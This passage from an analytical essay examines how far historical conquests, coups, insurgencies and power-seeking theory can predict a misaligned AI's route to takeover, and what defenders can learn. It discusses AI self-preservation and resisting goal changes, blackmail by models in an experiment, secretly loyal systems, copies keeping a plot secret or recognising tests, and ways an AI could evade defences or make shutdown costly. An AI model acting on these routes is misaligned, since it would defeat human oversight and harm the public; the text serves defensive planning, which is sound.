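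A planner can reasonably claim to have covered all of an AI's possible moves in an abstract game, but should doubt the same claim about a company, where the AI can interact with employees and software that nobody fully understands. The argument for uncontainability is weaker when it concludes that the AI will use an unlisted strategy than when it concludes only that we cannot prove a list of strategies is complete. Even if unknown strategies exist, familiar ones might be easier or good enough.

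### What physics, chaos and scarcity rule out

An AI has to obey the same physical laws as humans do. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses energy as an example. To change the physical world, an AI would have to get energy from a source such as sunlight, fuels or nuclear reactions, and move it to where it was needed. The essay predicts that even a superintelligence's power stations would be things that humans had at least considered, and cites AlphaZero, which rediscovered many openings that people had played for centuries.

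Physics sets some exact upper limits. For example, an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat into work (1 − 300/600), however clever its designer. This limit comes from thermodynamics, not from precedent. Early steam engines turned only about one percent of their heat into work, so an eighteenth-century observer who took the best existing engine as the limit would have been badly wrong. Physics rules out some strategies for an AI, such as any that need faster-than-light travel, but it doesn't rule out seizing a government by some unfamiliar means.

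The limits of prediction are more relevant to politics. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days, so measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Weather forecasts currently become less accurate than averages from past years after about ten days. If human brains or societies behave in a similar way, even a superintelligence could not make a plan today that relied on predicting what a particular official would say next spring.

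An AI could often succeed without long-range forecasts of chaotic systems. A skilled pinball player can keep the ball within reach of the flippers without calculating its whole path, and people build roofs and store food to cope with weather they cannot predict. An AI could similarly adjust as events unfold or prepare for several outcomes. It would need continued access to information and some means of acting on it, both of which a defender could try to cut off. Chaos therefore limits plans that must work without correction. It is also a weak reason to expect an AI's strategies to resemble those of human conspirators, who must keep adjusting too.

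Shared bottlenecks also restrict an AI. It needs computer chips and power, and it would often have to run experiments to build new technology. Kraus doubts that even a superintelligence could easily invent something as ambitious as self-replicating microscopic factories. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would extract far more from existing data, design its inventions to tolerate remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Neither side can calculate how much time this would save. A bottleneck can still help with coverage, because a defender who knows that every large-scale plan needs chips can monitor the chip supply without knowing the rest of the plan. However, an AI could still pass that check by persuading people to supply the chips willingly.

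### What an AI learns from human text

Training on human writing could keep both the goals and the methods of language models close to human ones. Many well-known examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake.

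Thorstad told GPT-4o, a model well behind the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model listed sensible strategies. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why that would be wrong. The test tells us more about the model's moral understanding than about its motivation, because a model can describe a harm correctly and still cause it, as the models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment did.

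In theory, training on human text makes a model more likely to use familiar strategies but doesn't rule out unfamiliar ones. A model that only continued the plots in that text would mostly stay within a list of human schemes. But recombining what people have written could produce new strategies, because nobody has read all the training text, and facts from two distant fields may together allow something that no expert in either field has thought of. Developers also train models by rewarding success, which can favour methods that appear in no text. Researchers can test whether language models go beyond their training text, especially in mathematics and software.

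### Subgoals that most agents would share

People may be able to predict an AI's intermediate goals even if they cannot predict its methods. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in almost any situation, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The clearest example is staying in operation, since an agent can do very little once it is switched off. Other examples are acquiring resources and information, and preventing people from changing the agent's goals.

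A simple count shows why the thesis is plausible. Suppose that an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the agent prefers to stay on in three cases out of four. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In their model, if one choice leads to a copy of every option that another choice offers, plus additional options, then at least as many arrangements of the agent's rewards favour the first choice as the second.

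Thorstad objects that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, that the agent can never leave. In the example above, dividing shutdown into ten harmless outcomes makes one of them the agent's favourite in 10 cases out of 13, so most agents would now choose a harmless outcome. A sensible agent would probably see little difference between the ten, but anyone who gives that answer must also explain why the original count of one against three was a good guide to the agent's behaviour. Thorstad adds that training does not draw an agent's values at random. A person who meets an old lady could rob, blackmail or murder her, or help her across the street, but having three harmful options and one helpful one doesn't make most people criminals.

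Thorstad also separates three claims that people often confuse: that power may help with many goals, that agents may pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Evidence for the first claim is not enough to establish the last. Money would help most people achieve their aims, but few of them would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. This criticism applies to arguments about whether an AI would become dangerously misaligned. It matters less to a planner who already assumes an AI willing to seize power and wants to know what it would need.

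Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but shows that it often fails to make a prediction. In Tarsney's framework, an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and something extra, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. Most real choices involve trade-offs instead. Take four possible outcomes and two positions:

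| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely | Raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each |
| Chance of success if three outcomes are acceptable | 1 | 5/6 |
| Chance of success if only one outcome is acceptable | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers position A, and one that is hard to please prefers position B. Neither position is more powerful in every respect, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals cannot predict its choice. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem. An agent's choice is easier to predict when it has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. In a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and costly,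 the thesis may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do.

Instrumental convergence suggests that a power-seeking AI would need to survive, gather resources and stop others from removing it. Human usurpers have needed to do the same, so a list of functions drawn from history probably includes those the AI would need. The argument sets no lower limit on what the AI could do, because wanting resources is different from being able to get them. It also doesn't identify the methods the AI would use, which many defences have to address.

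### Estimating what the record has missed

Statisticians can estimate how incomplete a list is. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the problem as drawing coloured balls from an urn and estimating the chance that the next ball has a new colour, given the colours drawn so far. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good found a simple answer, which Good published in 1953. If there are *n* cases so far and *N*₁ types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next case is of an unseen type is about *N*₁/*n*.

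Suppose a historian sorts 200 seizures of power by method and finds 30 methods that occur only once. If we remove one of the 200 cases at random, there is a 30/200, or 15 percent, chance that none of the other 199 used the same method. We can therefore estimate that the next seizure has about a 15 percent chance of using a method not found among the 200.

This estimate gives planners a base rate for failures of coverage, which they otherwise lack. It is also reasonably precise when its assumptions hold. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its average squared error at no more than about 0.618/*n*, however common or rare the types are. For 200 cases, that is a typical error of less than 6 percentage points.

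Like any base rate, the estimated chance of seeing a new type of case depends on how finely the cases are sorted. If a historian sorts 200 cases by function, every function may occur many times, and the estimated chance of a new one is then zero. If each event counts as its own type, all 200 types occur once and the estimate is 100 percent. A planner therefore learns very little from such an estimate without knowing how the historian sorted the cases.

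The method also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same population as the next one. Plotters imitate successful plots, which makes the cases less independent, and historians never hear of some plots that failed quietly. An AI would come from a different population, so the estimate applies only to the next human usurper. A planner needs a further argument to apply it to anything else.

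Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, uses the same formula for a problem closer to security. In fuzzing, a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software and watches for failures. Böhme compares this to ecologists sampling a rainforest, where 102 researchers needed 66 person-years to collect 129,494 arthropods of 6,144 species from less than half a hectare. Each new behaviour of the software is like a new species, and the number of behaviours seen only once indicates how much is probably left to discover. Some fuzzers choose the next input based on what they have already found, so the samples are not independent. Böhme's earlier *STADS* (2018) examines how far this biases the estimates.

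An attacker creates a much larger bias. Some software behaves in an interesting way only if a file begins with a particular sequence of characters. If that sequence is four bytes long, a random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of containing it. After a million uneventful tests, a tester can correctly conclude that the next random input will almost certainly be harmless, but an attacker who knows the sequence can type it in. Böhme therefore treats the estimate as a measure of security only against attackers whose resources and efficiency are no greater than the tester's. A misaligned AI that had read the defenders' list could choose a method that wasn't on it, and the 15 percent figure would then not apply to its choice.

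For such an adversary, the number of unseen types matters more than their past frequency. A related formula estimates that number as *N*₁²/(2*N*₂), where *N*₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If 15 methods on the historian's list occur twice, the formula estimates that the list lacks about 30 more (900/30). An AI needs to find only one of these, even though each may be very rare among human plotters.

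### When defences change the choice

Defenders also influence what an adversary does by blocking the strategies they know. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so its programmers penalise that. It then considers cocaine, and after they prohibit every known drug, it sets out to invent a new one. Later it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each prohibition rules out one plan and leaves a similar one as the best remaining option.

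When a government bans something profitable, people often find a neighbouring practice that stays just within the law. According to Arbital, the pattern should recur when a system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the setting is rich, and people cannot specify exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe is not rich in this sense, because an agent that may not play in the centre has no other square that works in almost the same way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects in a discussion of the Arbital entry that sensible developers would not build a system that maximises a crude goal and then patch it with prohibitions. His objection may be right about how to design an AI, but it is less help to defenders who already face a misaligned one and must decide which of its options to block.

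In Arbital's story, the early substitutes are new techniques for a familiar method, giving drugs, while the advertising campaign is a different method. Blocking therefore undermines a list of techniques first, though a list of methods may last somewhat longer.

The effect can be strong. Suppose that 1,000 strategies would work if nobody defended against them, and that defenders list 990 of them and block 99 percent of those. About 10 listed strategies remain open, along with the 10 that nobody listed, so a list that covers 99 percent of all the strategies omits about half of those still open.

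The example assumes that the defences stop none of the unlisted strategies, and that the AI is equally likely to find and use any open route. The result also depends on how well the defenders block what they know:

| Share of listed strategies blocked | Listed and open | Unlisted and open | Unlisted share of open routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 90% | 99 | 10 | 9% |
| 99% | About 10 | 10 | About 50% |
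| 99.9% | About 1 | 10 | About 91% |

The defenders in the last row are safer than those in the first because they have cut the open routes from 1,000 to about 11. But their record of past attacks is now a poor guide to the next attack. The 99 percent coverage is a share of the strategies that existed before anyone defended against them, whereas an adversary chooses from those that are left.

The list would be more useful if a model trained on human text favoured the strategies on it. If the model were five times as likely to use any given listed strategy as any unlisted one, the chance of an unlisted attack in the 99 percent row would fall from about 50 percent to about 17 percent. Without that preference, defences that also stopped 8 of the 10 unlisted strategies would lower the chance by the same amount, and would reduce the number of open routes from 20 to 12. Because defenders can't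 design measures around strategies they have never thought of, these defences would have to interfere with something that many strategies need, as a delay on large payments does.

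## Historical cases of seizing and keeping power

Nearly everyone who has seized power has needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to produce enough to pay for both. If most routes to power depend on cooperation, defenders can watch for attempts to secure that cooperation without knowing the rest of the plan. There is plenty of historical evidence about how usurpers won people over and how often they failed. To apply it to a misaligned AI, we need to know why each pattern held among humans and whether the same cause would affect a machine.

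### Three small armies

The best-known historical argument about AI takeover is in Kokotajlo (2020), *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, which compares what three Iberian commanders of the early sixteenth century started with and what they took.

| Commander | Own force | Opponent | Local help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons at landing | The Aztec empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors by the final assault | Took the capital, Tenochtitlán |
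| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The larger Inca empire, during a civil war and an epidemic | Some Inca generals, then puppet emperors | Spanish control, complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 men | Richer states around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannons | Allies gained from local conflicts | Held strategic ports |

Neither Cortés nor Pizarro relied on firepower alone. Cortés entered Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000 people, by asking for an audience with the emperor. He then took the emperor hostage and governed through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him, Cortés surprised it near the coast and added the survivors to his army. An uprising drove the Spaniards out of the city with heavy losses, but they returned the next year with a huge army of local allies, whom they later betrayed.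 Pizarro promised the Inca emperor peace and useful information, then ambushed his retinue and captured him.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents, little knowledge of the place, and leaders who are fighting one another. If so, an AI takeover would not require godlike technology. In one route Kokotajlo suggests, a human faction with AI advisers defeats a faction without them, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

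This argument supports a lower limit on what a misaligned AI could do, but it doesn't show that historical cases cover all the strategies an AI might use. It also assumes that an AI could gain an edge over its opponents comparable to the one these commanders had.

Critics of the essay, including Matthew Barnett, replied that disease mostly explained the Spanish conquests. Smallpox killed the emperor Cuitláhuac in 1520, soon after his forces had driven the Spaniards from Tenochtitlán. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac, and his sons were fighting a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted the caveat that small forces can take power at least in times of chaos, but dropped the caveat after reading three long histories of the conquests. The essay's best evidence against the disease explanation is Afonso, who benefited from neither plague nor civil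 war. But Afonso wanted only ports, and Portugal's advantage was greatest in ships and naval guns, so his case supports a weaker conclusion than the other two.

One answer in the debate that followed was to adjust for disease. If an epidemic cut an empire's strength by 90 percent, a force that beat an opponent 10,000 times its size in effect beat one 1,000 times its size, which is still remarkable. But strength may not fall in proportion to population. A state that loses its ruler, many of its officials and half its farmers within months may hardly be able to act.

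The phrase "small force" also leaves out Cortés's local allies, which is a bigger problem. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, between about one in 80 and one in 200 of the attackers were Spanish. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), calls it a myth that a few Spaniards conquered the empire alone. For the people of Tlaxcala, the city that sheltered Cortés after his defeat, this was a war against a hated neighbour, fought with the help of some useful foreigners. The case therefore shows that a small group can end up in control of a large coalition, which is different from defeating an empire unaided. An AI could exploit rivalries in the same way if competing companies or governments each believed that they could use it against the others.

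Kokotajlo also considers whether the cases are cherry-picked. Three such conquerors from one small region in one generation look like more than luck, and Kokotajlo had predicted a third case from Cortés and Pizarro before finding Afonso. Kokotajlo also writes that the conquistadors had few failures, which is wrong. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto took about 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States from 1539 and died there without conquering anything. Afonso himself failed to take Aden, the port near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513. The three famous victories therefore don't give us a base rate. One real success is enough to set a lower limit, but if it depended on great luck, we can learn little from it about what a typical attempt would achieve.

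Kokotajlo guesses that the conquistadors were more cunning than their opponents because they had more practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Restall likewise describes their methods as established routines. Their opponents had never faced such an enemy. No AI has practice at taking over countries, but Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might substitute for it. This is the weakest step in the comparison. Experience also partly favors the people defending against an AI, who, unlike the Aztecs, can read about Cortés.

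### Counting coups

The data on coups are better than the data on conquests because researchers have tried to count failed coups too. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged 14 earlier lists and checked each event against news archives. They counted illegal, overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive, and called an attempt successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 of them (49.7 percent) succeeded. They still update the data, and provisionally added an attempt in Niger in August 2026.

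Other researchers count coups differently. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, require a coup's success to last ten days. They dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. They also compare their counts with those of the political scientist Naunihal Singh and of Monty and Donna Marshall. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* covers the longest period and a wider range of events.

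| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

The success rate of about one half applies only to plotters who got as far as acting openly. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center lists 281 conspiracies separately, and including them lowers its success rate from 54 to 41 percent. Even that figure omits conspiracies that dissolved without being discovered.

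Plotters also choose when to act. Officers who expect a coup to fail usually don't attempt one, so the attempts we can count are ones that somebody thought worth the risk. An AI could time its attempt too, and might do so better because it can wait for years without ageing. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it within months would have a reason to act early, even if it would probably fail.

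The bigger obstacle to using these rates is that every plotter in Powell and Thyne's data already belonged to the state. Albrecht and colleagues separate coups by officers in the political elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, from coups by political outsiders, mostly in the middle and lower ranks. Outsiders led 286 of the 477 attempts, but insiders were much more likely to succeed. An AI that advised a general staff might have some of an insider's advantages, such as information and trust, but it could not give soldiers a lawful order. No plotter in the coup record was in that position, so the 50 percent figure can't serve as a first estimate for an AI.

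### Why soldiers join

Singh's explanation of coups in *Seizing Power* (2014) helps with this problem because it identifies what a plotter has to accomplish. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing". This definition is quoted in *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Good Authority's review of the book. People often think of a coup instead as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

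An officer who would suffer equally from backing a failed coup and from resisting a successful one does best to join whenever the rebels seem more likely than not to win, whatever their political aims. Joining makes the rebels a little more likely to win, which may persuade the next officer to join. Expectations that a coup will succeed or fail can therefore be self-fulfilling.

Singh interviewed officers who took part in seven coup attempts in Ghana, and most said that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises Singh's account of the 1991 Soviet coup as a case in which beliefs about whether soldiers would obey mattered more than force. The plotters had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, who spread the message that officers and soldiers were deserting the plot. The plotters became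 unsure that anyone would obey them and cancelled their attack on the parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

This explains why rebels rush to the radio station. According to Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact". The rebels announce that they have already won and that nearly all of the army is with them. A broadcast works because every officer hears it at once and knows that the others have heard it too. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, Singh contrasts this with the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó's announcement of an uprising in 2019, which he made on Twitter at about five in the morning with a few low-ranking soldiers behind him. Few officers would have seen it, and those who did could not tell whether anyone important was involved.

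Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and undecided officers began to lean towards them. Then the emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down, and nobody important could support it any longer. Orbach also points out that Singh's detailed cases come from only two countries. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks.

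If a coup's success depends on which side soldiers expect others to take, an AI would need less force to start one than the battle theory suggests. It would have to convince enough armed people that others were already on its side. Human soldiers would still act on such beliefs, but creating them has been getting harder. With hundreds of channels, no single message creates the shared certainty that a radio announcement once did, and officers who know that software can clone a voice may wait for confirmation from someone they trust. An AI could send each officer a different message, but it would struggle to make every officer confident that the others had believed theirs.

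The comparison with Chile's 1973 coup left open whether anyone has won over other people's soldiers without being there in person. The Iranian revolution is close to an example. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini lived in exile for more than 14 years while supporters copied and shared cassette tapes of his sermons. The shah left Iran in January 1979, Khomeini returned two weeks later, and the army declared itself neutral ten days after that. So a person can lead a movement from a distance with words. But Khomeini also had religious authority from before his exile and a network of clergy in Iran. An AI would have to acquire similar authority and a similar network, or work through a person who had them.

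### Uprisings and insurgencies

Mass movements have toppled governments without controlling the army. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. It counts a campaign as successful if it reached its stated goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent.

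They argue that people join peaceful campaigns more readily, and that a large, varied crowd gives soldiers and officials more reason to change sides. For example, a policeman hesitates to shoot if his sister might be in the crowd. Success rates have changed over time even among humans. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that since 2010 fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and about 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded. Predictions based on the earlier averages would have been considerably too high.

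An AI could try to use a mass movement by hiding its role in it, but the finding matters more for people who might have to resist an AI. They could still protest in public squares and go on strike. Their success would depend on whether a crowd could influence the machines guarding the government and whether the government needed the strikers' work.

Insurgents have usually needed much longer. *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a RAND Corporation study by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, examined 89 insurgencies and found that a typical modern one lasted about ten years. Governments won 28 and lost 26, 19 had mixed outcomes, and 16 were still going on. *Paths to Victory* (2013), another RAND study, by Christopher Paul and colleagues, compared winning and losing governments in 71 completed insurgencies. Every winning government had cut the insurgents' tangible support, shown commitment to defeating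 them, and adapted as the insurgents changed their methods. No losing government had done all three.

A result this clean deserves some suspicion, because the researchers knew who had won when they judged whether a government had been committed or adaptable. Tangible support is easier to judge objectively. It means recruits, weapons, money, information and places to hide, and it matters because fighters cannot continue without supplies. An AI would depend on supplies at least as much as guerrillas do, since it needs computer chips and electricity and cannot produce either in a remote village.

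### A coup without soldiers

The strongest argument that past coups will stop being a guide comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which begins by asking why mature democracies so rarely suffer coups. Its answer, which resembles Singh's, is that soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Anyone who wants to seize power has to persuade some of them to act, and ordinary people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been an important check throughout history.

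AI could remove this check by doing the soldiers' work. If robots and autonomous weapons replaced enough troops and obeyed one person, that person would not have to persuade anybody. This would not require automating the whole army, because in past coups a few battalions were enough when they could stop others from intervening. On this argument, most of the historical pattern would still hold, including how little force a coup needs, but a coup would no longer need human cooperation.

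Forethought identifies three ways this could happen. Leaders might openly build AI systems that are loyal only to them. Somebody inside an AI company might train systems to be secretly loyal, and those systems could pass the loyalty on when they help build their successors. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than any human at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Plotters with such access could also manipulate the beliefs that Singh describes. In one of the study's scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser used by the whole military, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support. That would solve the problem of too many channels, since everyone would rely on the same one.

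The plotters in these scenarios are people, and the AI does what they want. The argument changes for a misaligned AI, which would not have to be loyal to anyone but would have to control the machines, either because the military had installed it in them or because it had broken in. Forethought notes that the two dangers can combine, since a would-be dictator might seize power using AI systems that only pretend to be obedient, and then lose it to them.

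All three routes depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and two also require governments or armies to install it widely. Until they do, anyone seizing power will still need soldiers, so much of the evidence from past coups remains relevant. Forethought expects the need for soldiers' agreement to disappear, so it recommends measures that would make seizing power depend on other people's agreement instead. These measures include dividing command over military AI among several people, buying it from several suppliers, and fitting weapons with a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement.

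### What rulers have needed from the ruled

People who seize power have also depended on others to keep it. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed a general theory of this dependence in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Every ruler has a winning coalition, the supporters whose loyalty keeps the ruler in office, drawn from a larger group called the selectorate. The size of the coalition affects how a ruler governs. A ruler with $100 million to spend can give 100 generals $1 million each. A million voters would get only $100 each, and would probably prefer a road or a hospital. According to this theory, autocrats treat most people badly because they need the support of only a few.

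The few people whose support keeps a dictator in power can also remove him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 percent, in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32. A ruler who relies on soldiers to control the population also gives them the means to take over. If machines replaced both these supporters and the soldiers, a human dictator would no longer face this danger, unless the machines were themselves misaligned.

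Rulers also need workers. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that many recent autocrats have moved from terror to manipulating information, persuading citizens that they are competent and silencing or buying off the minority who know better. One reason is that a modern economy needs educated workers, who are harder to terrorise without damaging their work. This restraint would also weaken if AI could do those workers' jobs.

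*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, builds on this dependence to describe how humans could lose control without anyone staging a coup or any AI planning one. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human participation. Besides voting, people can quit, strike, stop buying, or refuse orders. Each time an organisation replaces people with cheaper and better AI, it has a little less reason to care what people want. A government that collects most of its taxes from automated companies has less to lose from unhappy citizens. Those companies can then spend their wealth on shaping laws and opinions, which makes it harder for people to reverse the change.

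The "resource curse" that Forethought points to is a partial precedent. Governments that live on oil or minerals, rather than on taxing citizens, tend to become less accountable. This supports the direction of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, since it shows what can happen when revenue no longer depends on the population. But even an oil state needs soldiers, engineers and officials, so the precedent doesn't show how far the process would go if a government needed none of them. The curse is also not inevitable, since Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them. Countries that write protections into law while their citizens still have bargaining power might keep theirs too as AI develops.

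Gradual disempowerment is hard to fit into a list of strategies drawn from history because every step is ordinary business, such as a company buying software or a ministry cutting its staff. A defender watching for coups and conspiracies would not notice it.

### Would an AI want prosperous subjects?

Economists have a reason to expect that even an AI in full control would not ruin humanity. Mancur Olson observed in 1993 that a bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who settles there to rule does better by taking a share each year and leaving the villagers enough to keep producing. Olson called this stake in the villagers' output an encompassing interest. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies the idea to an AI that cares nothing for people but wants what they produce.

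Suppose an AI can seize everything now and get 100, after which discouraged people produce only 20 a year for it to take. It can instead tax them and get 50 every year. If it taxes, it gets 50 less this year but 30 more in each later year. In Thompson's model, the AI prefers to tax if it values income next year at least 62.5 percent as much as the same income this year, because (100 − 50)/(100 − 20) = 0.625. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

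The most important number is the 20, which is what the AI can get after it has taken everything. It is low because the AI needs human workers. If robots could use the same land and power stations to produce 60 a year, seizing everything would yield more both now and later, so even a patient AI would do better to seize than to tax. Olson's bandit never had that option. Thompson replies in a footnote that trade can benefit even a side that is better at everything, because the AI would gain by leaving simple tasks to people and doing harder ones itself. This holds only if people produce more than the AI could make from the energy and land they use.

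Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal, but it might harm people as a side effect of other work, and they might pay it to stop if they had something it wanted. The encompassing interest is a good argument against the claim that a powerful misaligned AI would certainly destroy humanity, but it gives little reason to doubt that the AI would seize power, since the stationary bandit also seizes the village. Thompson accepts that the same logic applies to enslavement.

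The two sides might also strike a bargain before either seized anything. Most human conflicts do not end in war, because fighting destroys some of what both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein examines whether the same would hold between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Suppose they dispute resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by going to war. If both think the odds are even, each expects 40 from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no division can satisfy both.

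Goldstein argues that such disagreements are especially likely with AI because its abilities are hard to measure and nobody has seen a war between humans and AI. A bargain may also break down if one side is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise to keep to the terms later. Human enemies have often limited their wars by sparing each other's cities or respecting a border, but an AI may have no cities or territory. History suggests that rivals usually keep the peace when they can estimate each other's strength and enforce a deal, and both conditions could be missing between humans and an AI.

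### Secrets among copies

A plot that needs many people is hard to keep secret. If each member independently has a 2 percent chance of giving it away, a group of five has about a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret (0.98⁵), while a group of a hundred has about a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰). This is one reason why conspirators keep their groups small and why large undertakings that require secrecy often fail.

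The same formula does not apply to a hundred copies of one AI model. People leak for their own reasons, such as a guilty conscience, heavy drinking or the hope of a reward. Copies of a model have the same training and tendencies, so if one would keep the secret in a given situation, the others probably would too.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the model never leaks and a 10 percent chance that a flaw makes each copy leak one time in five. Each copy's average chance of leaking is still 2 percent, but the chance that the whole group stays silent is very different.

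| Members of the plot | Five members stay silent | A hundred members stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who leak independently | 90% | 13% |
| Copies that may share a flaw | 93% | 90% |
| Copies that always act alike | 98% | 98% |

Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they would work on different tasks with different instructions. Even so, a plot among copies could grow large without the risk that large human plots run. The copies also would not need to recruit one another, and recruitment is when many human conspirators get caught.

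The same similarity helps defenders. Developers can question a model a thousand times and erase its memory after each attempt, which nobody can do with a suspected traitor. If copies had the flaw in the example, and leaked as readily in tests as in real use, 50 tests would almost certainly expose it. One confession would also cast suspicion on every copy. But a model that never leaks, or that recognises the tests, would pass. Defenders can restore some independence by having another developer's model watch the first, as long as the two do not share the flaw or find a reason to cooperate.

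### What an AI depends on

An AI also has weaknesses that no human conspirator has had. Other people own the computers it runs on. Its developers can record what it writes, change its goals through further training, or restore an earlier version. A large AI system needs a data centre, so it is harder to hide than a rebel officer. RAND's finding about tangible support therefore seems likely to carry over, because defenders might notice unexplained use of computing power and cut it off.

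How much this helps depends on where the AI is running. If it had copied itself to computers abroad, or if a friendly government protected it, it would have the kind of sanctuary that has let many insurgencies survive. Smaller and more efficient models would also be easier to hide. In a coup of the kind Forethought describes, the plotters might control the data centres.

Thompson's simplest model shows another limit on this power. In it, people can punish a misbehaving AI by capping its computing power and electricity or cutting off its internet access, but the threat works only if carrying it out would harm them less than tolerating the misbehaviour. A company that uses an AI to draft letters can switch it off on suspicion alone. Once the same system runs hospitals, payments and food deliveries, switching it off might do more harm than a moderate theft, and an AI that understood this could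 take a great deal before anyone acted. The gradual replacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe would therefore weaken people's threat to switch off the AI as well as their power to strike. To keep the threat credible, a society would have to maintain enough trained people and independent systems to manage without the AI for a while, and keep paying for them through all the years when they seemed unnecessary.

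## Observed fraud, influence operations and AI incidents

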